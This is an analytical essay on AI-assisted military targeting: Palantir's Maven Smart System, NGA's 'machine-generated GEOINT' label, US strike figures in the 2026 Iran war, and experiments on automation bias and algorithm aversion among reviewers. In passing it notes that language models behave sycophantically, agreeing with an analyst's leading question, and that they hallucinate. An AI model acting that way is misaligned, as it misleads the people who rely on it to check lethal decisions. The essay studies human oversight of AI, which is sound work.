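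An accepted detection can become a nomination within seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process at a Palantir event in March 2026. Awesome Capital (2026) reports that he narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot and summed up the procedure as "left click, right click, left click". Flecto's summary of the video describes a one-click nomination to a "target board", laid out like an office project tracker, where each target moves through columns from deliberate or dynamic to in execution and complete. How well later reviewers can assess a target depends largely on how much of the evidence is attached to its entry on the board. If they see only "launcher" and a location, they have someone else's conclusion without the evidence for it.

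The software then recommends how to strike. For Stanley's car, it proposed a .50-calibre machine gun mounted on a Stryker armoured vehicle. It compares options on criteria such as distance and fuel, which do not test whether the target is labelled correctly. A user can measure a distance on the map but must check with a vehicle's unit to confirm its fuel. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published how the software weighs the criteria or which options it drops before the user sees a list.

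Finally, the user orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through the same feeds. Stanley said this work used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Joining the systems presumably prevents copying mistakes, such as a mistyped grid reference. But at each handover, another person also saw the truck and might have asked what was under the tarpaulin. Nobody appears to have published a count of the errors people made or caught during handovers.

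### From approval to firing

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Its representatives also told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that a military can automate parts of the platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the software completes the connection from the sensor to the weapon's firing circuit (Rozouvan, 2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

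Palantir gave two examples of human approval. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In the other example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. A representative presented this as part of an automated strike "that works". Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to however far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. These accounts come from the company selling the software, so they are better evidence of what it offers than of how armed forces operate.

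In the Link 16 example, two people have to act, but there may be only one check of the intelligence. A pilot who receives a location and the word "launcher" has no new evidence, so releasing the missile just carries out the earlier judgement. With a camera on the truck and a minute to look, the pilot could still notice the drainpipe. The soldier may be the best-placed reviewer if the truck is in plain sight, but an analyst with a large screen and the original files could do better than a soldier looking at a still image on a phone.

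### What language models add

The Smart System accesses large language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The original model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to replace in 2026 after a contract dispute. A reviewer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again when it is replaced.

The Palantir documents that CSIS saw list several tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build and release functions that run on language models. So the unit might have built the tool that summarises evidence about the truck itself. As CSIS describes them, the documents don't specify who would have to test such a tool before the unit used it.

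Palantir's 2023 demonstration, set in a fictional conflict, suggests how an analyst might work with such tools. According to *A military chatbot can create battle plans*, the user received an alert, asked for more details and got a satellite image in which a detection model had located an enemy tank. The user sent a drone to look, confirmed the tank on video and only then asked for three courses of action. NDTV's *US military could use AI chatbots for war planning, Palantir demo suggests*, citing Wired, describes another demonstration in which the chatbot inferred the type of enemy unit from the pattern of equipment.

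The drone flight in the first demonstration is a good check because it produced new evidence that could have contradicted the detection. In more recent examples, the software does more. In a March 2026 blog post that CSIS describes, Palantir showed detections from drone sensors going to an AI agent, which generated insights and recommended next steps. An analyst can still open the images behind such a recommendation, but will probably read the text first.

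Text of this kind is harder to check than a box. A box makes one claim about a marked set of pixels, and the pixels are right there. Suppose the software instead produces this sentence: "A mobile launcher returned to a known weapons store at 10:41, and its crew contacted their commander." To check it, a reviewer has to establish at least five things:

- The vehicle is a launcher.
- It is the same vehicle that visited earlier.
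- The warehouse is still a weapons store.
- The radio call came from the crew.
- The person they called is their commander.

The image bears on the first claim and perhaps the second. The others depend on the track, an old report and an intercept. If each of the five claims independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that the whole sentence is true is only 77 percent, although nothing in its wording sounds doubtful.

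Links from each claim to its source would help a lot, and a language model could speed up checking by retrieving those sources or listing evidence against its own conclusion. But links do not show what the summary left out. If another intercept placed the radio inside a building and the model did not mention it, the reviewer could check every citation and still miss the contradiction. Some conclusions also have no simple source to link to. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, which no sensor records.

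Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a weak substitute. According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the US military knows that language models tend towards sycophancy, escalation, bias and hallucination (inventing facts) but lacks sufficient fixes for any of them. Sycophancy is a particular problem in review. The wording of an analyst's question, such as "this is a launcher, isn't it?", may lead the chatbot to agree.

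### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

The NGA labels intelligence products made with AI "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, mostly imagery and maps). The label is a partial remedy for readers who do not know how much of a report came from software. Whitworth, then the agency's director, described it in June 2025 (Freedberg, 2025, *‘No human hands’*, Breaking Defense).

Whitworth said that the label marks products that have "not been touched by human hands" and are "100 percent machine-generated". He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could assess the product and perhaps ask more questions. The label also contains a matrix showing whether software handled the dissemination of the product or the "exploitation" of the image, which means extracting information from it. If software only sent out an analyst's report, somebody has examined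 the image, but if it also did the exploitation, the commander who opens the product may be its first human reader.

Software also generates the label, using information about each product. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release a picture of the template or the full text of its disclosures. So outsiders cannot tell whether the label includes the image's date, the model's error rate or the confidence of a detection. From what Whitworth disclosed, the label describes how the product was made, and readers would need other information to judge how likely the product is to be wrong.

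In the same talk, he named targeting as one of the situations in which a human may need to double-check a model's output. He did not explain, at least in the published account, whether untouched products are therefore kept out of targeting or whether the commander who receives one is supposed to check it. It is also unclear whether the label stays with an NGA product when it enters the Smart System. If the product's contents appear on the map without the label, a user may mistake a machine's reading of the truck for an analyst's.

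Some later accounts date these products to June 2026. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews (2026), Whitworth said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by then. The article also includes his remark about human hands, but he made that remark a year earlier, about products already in circulation. It describes him as speaking in March 2026 as NGA director, although his successor had taken over in November 2025. The NGA may have planned some expansion for June 2026, such as products written by language models, but no public source seems to confirm that it happened.

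The idea was already around in 2024, when Whitworth told reporters that computer vision "sometimes renders automatic findings and text" and that the agency could train models to do this while its people were asleep, according to the *Whitworth transcript* (2024). In May 2026, his successor promised an AI "blueprint" that would cover "maturing AI governance", among much else, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). The blueprint would be a natural place to publish the label's wording.

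### What the reviewer can check

For most items on the screen, a reviewer can check something at a glance and has to go elsewhere for the rest.

| Item | What the reviewer can check on screen | What requires another source | What public accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow box | Whether an object of the right size and shape is there | Other angles, earlier images, the model's test results | Whether the user sees the score and the threshold |
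| Intercept or report on the map | Whether it is close to the truck | The original, with its date and margin of error | How the map distinguishes old records from new |
| Blue outline | Whether a listed site is nearby | The current no-strike list and recent local information | How quickly changes to the list reach the map |
| Ranked strike options | Distances | Each unit's fuel and weapons | How the software ranks options, and which it leaves out |
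| Written summary | Whether it fits the visible image | Every record behind it | Whether each claim has a link to its source |
| Machine-generated product | Which steps software performed, if the label is attached | The original image | The label's full text and the product's error rate |

The age of the data may be the easiest of these to overlook. Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now see it within minutes, with detections already marked. That helps when the target is a moving truck, but the same map may place a ten-minute-old image over a ten-year-old record of what the warehouse contains. Palantir's documents describe "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", which presumably means that everyone's screen updates together, but those screens can all still show an old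 record.

The detector almost certainly produces a confidence score for each box, but public descriptions of the yellow boxes do not mention one. Showing the score would help reviewers find borderline cases, as long as they also knew how common launchers were in the area.

The software also discards alternatives that a reviewer would want to know about. A detector may have scored the load at 0.52 as a launcher and 0.47 as pipe, and a tracker may have chosen between two trucks on a slight difference in position. If the display shows only the chosen option, a near tie looks the same as an easy case. An experienced analyst might guess that a long covered load is ambiguous, but would have no similar reason to doubt the track.

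### "Accept, accept, accept"

Cukor's estimate that people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data is a good argument for a shared platform. If software does the gathering, the analyst has more time to think about what the truck is carrying. But the figure is an offhand recollection by the programme's founding chief, and it describes work before Maven, so it isn't evidence of how analysts spend their time now.

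Militaries may not have used the time saved to consider targets more carefully. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had about 2,000, according to both CSIS and Whitworth. The smaller cell produces much more per person, but it has far fewer people to notice a mistake. Manson told GZERO Media that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

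She describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came around. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them.

This is a secondhand account of one soldier's experience. He may have stopped doubting the system because it kept being right, and anyone using a very accurate detector would accept nearly all of its suggestions. The account doesn't say how many targets he should have rejected. He may not have known, since he could not see the reasons for each suggestion and assessments after a strike do not routinely establish what the target was. Without that feedback, a long run of accepted targets would feel much the same to him whether the detector was right 99 percent of the time or 60 percent.

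## How much can a person check in the time available?

The artillery targeter who clicked "accept" could have asked for the evidence behind each box, but only if he had time to read it. The time available for each target depends on how many targets are waiting and how many people are reviewing them. Officials and reporters have published many figures for the number of targets. Some count targets that forces struck, others count targets that software "processed", and the most dramatic figure began as a goal.

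### Targets struck in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Defense One reported the number at the time, citing fact sheets and statements from US military units. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it at a briefing on 2 March, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026).

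It covers only US strikes. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds more than 750 Israeli targets for the same day, while Airwars cites an Israeli announcement of 500. Totals for the same campaign also vary depending on whether they count bombs, strikes or targets. In roughly the first five days, the Israeli military reported more than 5,000 bombs and 2,500 strikes, while Airwars put the number of targets at around 2,000 for the first four days.

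The US pace then fell, rose again as Iran's air defences weakened, and settled after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day, a range CSIS estimated from official releases. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days. The 28 March edition gives a total of more than 11,000, an increase of roughly 310 a day over 16 days. By 6 April CENTCOM's total had passed 13,000, which implies a little over 200 a day after 28 March, although rounding makes that rate uncertain.

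Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the force "leveraged" Maven for strikes on all 13,000 targets. He may have meant that Maven proposed the targets, or only that staff used it to schedule aircraft against targets they already had. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A count of strikes also leaves out the nominations that reviewers examined and rejected.

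### Targets processed

The capacities of 1,000 targets a day, and 5,000 once Maven had language models, come from Manson's interview with GZERO Media. They probably originated with an unnamed NGA official who, according to CSIS's account of Manson's book, said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. The two sets of figures match if the starting capacity was about 100 targets a day.

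Neither account defines "process". It could mean that software placed 5,000 candidates on a map, or that staff reached a decision on all 5,000, and the second would require far more human work. Neither figure is a count of strikes. The US strike total for the first 13 days of the war was only slightly more than the claimed capacity for a single day.

According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, whereas Israel had previously produced about 50 a year.

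### A thousand decisions an hour

The highest rate appears to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to meet "a new vision" in which firing units would make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". The figure is therefore a hoped-for rate for more than one unit, and it includes decisions to reject targets as well as to approve them.

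Later versions dropped these qualifications, though Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* kept the word "goal" in its text. A Defense News headline from the same month, which survives in SD Québec's *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024), changed "decisions" to "hit". According to MeriTalk, the NGA's director still called the goal a vision in 2025. After the war with Iran began, Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* suggested that the head of US Central Command had "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached it. His remark was about processes that once took hours, so it is weak support for any particular hourly rate. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) gives "a thousand decisions" another meaning, identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour.

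No public account seems to show a unit sustaining 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, in an exercise or in combat.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco is also the first source for the claim that a cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She writes that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, so some of them may have supported it from elsewhere. She and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one interim exercise. Her comparison includes no target counts or error rates for either cell, and she omitted operational details because the system was in use.

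The Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In the earliest one, the algorithm had to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at an Army base. That is a fair test of whether the software can pass a target to a rocket launcher, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone would notice that the software had misidentified a target.

The claim has also grown over time. The NGA's director said in 2025 that the small team could "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell, according to Breaking Defense, and Tech Brew applied the 20-person figure to the war with Iran. An exercise result does not show how many people reviewed targets in a real campaign, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published that number.

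In Scarlet Dragon, passing the target digitally to the Marines who fired at it took 743 minutes in 2020 and later less than one, according to a general from the corps, whose talk Army Times covered. These figures measure elapsed time, not the time a person spent examining the target. A target can sit in a queue for 12 hours and get one minute of anybody's attention, and software that removes the wait does not necessarily shorten that minute. The same caution applies to Central Command's statement, which Manson relayed to Hendrix, that AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds.

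### From targets a day to minutes a target

Suppose a force keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes about 30 people on eight-hour shifts. That provides 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of reviewers' time a day. If reviewers on duty do nothing but review, and the work arrives evenly, the time for each nomination is as follows.

| Volume | Where the figure comes from | One reviewer per nomination | Two reviewers who must agree |
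|---|---|---|---|
| 400 a day | Middle of the later strike rate in Iran | 36 minutes | 18 minutes each |
| 1,000 a day | Claimed capacity before language models | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each |
| 5,000 a day | Claimed capacity with language models | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes each |
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders' hope | 36 seconds | 18 seconds each |

Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to do. For the truck by the warehouse, a thorough check might take this long (the times are guesses, but not wild ones):

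- 30 seconds to compare the box with the pixels
- 5 minutes to replay 20 places where the tracker could have switched vehicles, at 15 seconds each
- 3 minutes to open the intercept and count the other vehicles within its margin of error
- 3 minutes to find the date and origin of the report on the warehouse
- 2 minutes to look for recent signs of civilians

These checks take 13.5 minutes in total, which just fits in the time available at 1,000 nominations a day. At 5,000 a day, the reviewer could look at the box and replay about half of the track. At 1,000 an hour, the reviewer has 36 seconds and could look only at the box, though that is still longer than the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers reportedly spent per target in Gaza.

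Requiring two people to agree does not give either of them more time. With 7.2 minutes each, both reviewers may check the box and the track, then run out of time before either opens the intercept. They could divide the evidence between them, but then only one person checks each item, so the second signature adds less than it appears to.

The average also overstates the time available when nominations arrive in bursts. If 200 of the day's 1,000 nominations arrive within an hour and cannot wait, the ten reviewers have three minutes for each. Such bursts are most likely with dynamic targets like the truck, which may drive away.

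None of this arithmetic can convert the first day's strikes into a review time. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and CSIS reports that US forces worked from a long-standing target list. If the same ten posts had prepared 1,000 targets over six months, each target could have had about 43 hours of attention. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes, as some commentary does, therefore says nothing useful about how carefully anyone checked them. (A careful review can still go out of date, as the record behind the Minab school strike did.)

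The later rate may be closer to the pace of review. CSIS suggests that the military was adding targets more slowly by then, because it had used up the original list and new targets take time to identify and validate. But reviewers also spend time on the nominations they reject. If they rejected half, 400 strikes would require 800 reviews. Ten posts would have 18 minutes for each review, which looks workable, while three posts would have 5.4 minutes. Outsiders don't know which number of posts is closer to the actual one.

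### Minutes of attention

People tend to miss more the longer they keep watch. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began research for the Royal Air Force into why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed signals late in their watch. His paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 percent in the second, and slightly more in the second hour. Psychologists call this pattern the vigilance decrement.

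Mackworth's task resembles the work Maven was built to take over, in which analysts searched drone video frame by frame for objects that, as Newsmax puts it, "might appear for only a moment". Software does not tire over a two-hour watch, so automation removes that human weakness. But it can also give people something new to monitor. An analyst who sits "on the loop" of a nomination queue is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers. A reviewer who has to open and decide each case is more active, and their performance may decline less.

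People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this on radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and they missed 12 percent.

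The study is so useful because the images were identical, though the radiologists may also have tried harder because they knew they were being studied. It seems reasonable to expect something similar when experts search other images, including when they look for launchers.

For someone reviewing a machine's nominations, however, the rare item is the machine's mistake. Suppose reviewers miss errors at the same rates as those radiologists missed cancers. If a detector is right half the time, 1,000 nominations contain 500 errors, and reviewers miss 60. If it is right 99.5 percent of the time, there are five errors, and reviewers miss one or two. The more accurate detector is clearly preferable, but reviewers catch only 70 percent of its errors, compared with 88 percent for the less accurate one. A force that improves its software should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share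 of the errors, even before counting any tendency to trust the machine, which researchers have tested separately.

### Where the saved time goes

The case for automation is that it frees reviewers from work that requires little judgement. Probasco describes the older process as manual and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Army colonel who led the AI targeting work at the 18th Airborne Corps reported that AI cut the time needed for a decision in a simulated fight from as much as five hours to one and improved accuracy. In another exercise, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less reliable and worked with its developers to improve it. People busy copying coordinates between systems are less likely to notice such problems.

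A later CSET study extends the argument to planning. It proposes decision-support software for the 72-hour cycle in which staff plan each day's air sorties, and predicts that the work would take fewer people and less time while "maintaining quality and human judgement". A shorter cycle could improve review if staff used fresher intelligence, or weaken it if someone had less time to object.

Ranking cases by risk could help even more. If software marks 4,500 of the 5,000 nominations that allowed 2.9 minutes each as easy, and reviewers spend one minute on each of those, the remaining 500 get almost 20 minutes each, enough for the whole check of the truck. But a ranking that relies on the detector's own confidence will mark its confident mistakes as easy, so they will get only one minute of review. Even a moderately good ranking would still be better than giving every case the same short look.

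Critics counter that forces use the savings to process more targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that routine use risks sacrificing human consideration for speed. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding. These concerns are informed judgements rather than measurements.

The advocates' figures give a rough estimate of how much analysis each target could get. If analysis once took only 3 percent of people's time, as Cukor recalled, and software eliminated data-gathering altogether, each person would have about 33 times as many minutes for analysis. Each target could then get more human analysis than before, as long as the number of targets per person rose less than 33-fold. With a tenfold rise, each could get more than three times as much. But if 20 people did the work of 2,000, the number of targets per person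 would rise a hundredfold, and each target would get at most a third of the analysis it used to get.

That result is too rough to rely on heavily, because Cukor was speaking loosely, the 2,000 people did many jobs, and the software may do some of the analysis well enough that people need less time. But it does show that the same system can free time through automation and still leave reviewers with less time per target.

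Records from the software could largely show whether reviewers spend the time it saves on checking nominations or on processing more of them. Maven could presumably log how long each nomination stayed open, which sources the reviewer consulted, and whether the reviewer rejected it. The Pentagon would also need to know how many people were reviewing, and how often they caught errors that testers had planted in the queue. If minutes per nomination rose along with the catch rate, reviewers used the saved time for checking. If both fell while nominations per reviewer rose, they used it to process more targets. Shorter reviews with a steady catch rate would suggest that the software had taken over work people no longer needed to do.

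Figures of this kind do not seem to be public. The Pentagon has instead released a figure for its users' total use of language models, which Breaking Defense reported as 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text these models process) a day during the air war. Any useful release would have to separate targets prepared before the war from those found during it, since an average across both could suggest adequate review time even if several hundred dynamic targets got less than a minute each.

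## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Without catch rates from real targeting cells, the best evidence comes from experiments. Researchers who know the right answer give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record how they respond. Automation bias would lead a reviewer to approve the truck with the drainpipe. Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting an automated output that is more reliable than the alternative. It could lead the same reviewer to dismiss a real launcher because a machine had found it.

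### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The experiment went as follows:

1. Respondents did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
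2. In each of ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden, and then gave an answer.
3. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Whether the advice was right was random.
4. They kept their answer or changed it.

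Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were two options, so it would have disagreed with respondents about half the time. They therefore switched to match it in at most about 46 percent of disagreements.

How often participants switched their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for people with a little background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret the 20 percent rate among novices as aversion to AI and the 25 percent peak as automation bias.

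The measure does not fully support that interpretation. The curve includes every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one, so it shows who relied on the AI more but not who caught more of its errors.

Most respondents were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an AI described as extensively tested, so some of the switching was probably sensible. Yet describing the AI as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who got every practice round right responded more to the description, changing their answers about 20 percent of the time for an AI described as well tested and 16 percent for one described as still in testing.

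### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the table, a round is "easy" if the respondent could work out the right answer from the picture and a guide.

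| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, easy rounds (95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) |
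| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow it. After adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimated that a cadet's odds of following it when it was wrong were about 61 percent lower. Cadets made this mistake only 20 times, so the size of the difference is uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 81 percent lower), though its direction is fairly secure.

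(The switching rates in the table come from the paper's main comparison. Its summary statistics give higher ones, 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for cadets, and the paper does not explain the gap. On either count, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often.)

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in a real cell if the testing were informative, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description said. The result therefore also suggests that officers will defer more to a system because they have been told it passed its tests, which matters when a developer describes its models as matching human performance without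 publishing error rates.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their own model gives little support to the AI part of that explanation, since neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Other differences could have contributed. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of the 529 whom the course director invited, and earned a small course bonus for taking part. They all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The aircraft were no harder to identify in one year than in the other, so Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter, but people had three more years to learn that AI makes mistakes.

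The bottom row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues conclude was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Cadets had 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about 258 of them. The researchers counted 229 of those as aversion because the cadet's answer did not change. But a cadet who was right from the start had no reason to change, and cadets had got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, so the cadet and the AI probably agreed in most of the 229 rounds.

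The survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. It tested only whether people accept a wrong answer, so it could not show whether they notice something the machine has missed, such as a launcher with no box around it.

### When there is nothing to check against

People deferred far more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone war were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each round they saw eight greyscale images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile.

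The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory version changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In an online version with 423 people, they changed it 67.3 percent of the time and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, so accuracy fell less over a whole session. It had told everyone beforehand that it could be wrong. A humanlike body made little difference, since participants deferred 65.1 percent of the time even to a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

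The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare these rates directly with the cadets'. The most important difference may be that people could check the answer against the picture in the easy aircraft rounds, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Nobody told Holbrook's participants afterwards whether they had been right. They rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and they were more likely to change their answer when they felt less sure. Those who kept their answer were initially about 66 percent confident, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it.

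An analyst who can zoom in on the truck's load is more like a cadet in an easy round. The same analyst is closer to Holbrook's participants when they have to judge whether the track switched vehicles an hour ago and the software has not kept the video.

One encouraging result was that participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, so the robot was less able to persuade them to strike than to hold fire. Holbrook and colleagues also warn that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They designed it to make people feel uncertain about a grave decision, so it is better evidence about that feeling than about target identification.

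### Experts at their own work

Neither experiment used people who identify targets for a living, and expertise might change the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for this. It reviews experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations and tries to work out why some found automation bias and others did not.

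Much of the evidence for bias came from online workers paid to do quick tasks, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts tasks resembling their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found no evidence of it also used experts on familiar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to examine the advice carefully.

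That would be good news for targeting cells, whose staff have strong reason to care. But Ziadeh and Knoche counted studies without combining their effect sizes, and their counts are inconsistent, since they report nine studies that found bias but describe ten. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed had recruited the experts the system was meant for.

An experiment on radiologists gives a less comfortable answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell as follows:

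- from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers
- from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers
- from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers

Experience helped a lot, yet the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The participants were specialists doing a task from their own job with the image in front of them, so the study is a closer parallel to imagery analysis than any survey of students. It also shows that having the image is not enough to ensure that people catch mistakes. However, it was a laboratory study with invented advice. Mammogram ratings are also a matter of degree, so a radiologist may drift towards a suggested rating more easily than an analyst would mistake a load of pipe for a launcher.

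Software can also influence experts without giving them an answer. Fingerprint examiners use a system that searches a database and lists possible matches in order of similarity. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled these lists. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first. A targeting platform that ranks nominations or weapons could direct its users' attention in the same way.

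Attention matters most for catching what the machine has missed. Ziadeh and Knoche report that when people search images or text, mental fatigue can lead them to look only at what the AI has highlighted. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, automatic cues did not help participants find or classify more threats while they were alert. As participants tired, those with cues kept detecting threats about as well but became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer using such cues might judge the truck about as well as before but be less likely to ask for another look.

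### Rejecting a machine that is right

The study closest to the real job suggests that people trust the machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested a replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

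A researcher who worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross on what appears to be the same study wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The researcher also argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence, and that repeating the claim risks turning it into conventional wisdom. The complaint is fair, since until recently hardly any of the evidence came from soldiers.

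But reviewers who approve fewer strikes are not necessarily catching more errors, because those who distrust a system may reject its good nominations along with its bad ones. Their reluctance is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the system is at least as reliable as the human officers. If it is less reliable, the Israeli personnel were right to be wary of it. Their caution about collateral damage might also protect civilians even if they could not tell good nominations from bad ones, because it would stop some of the most harmful strikes whether or not the nominations were good.

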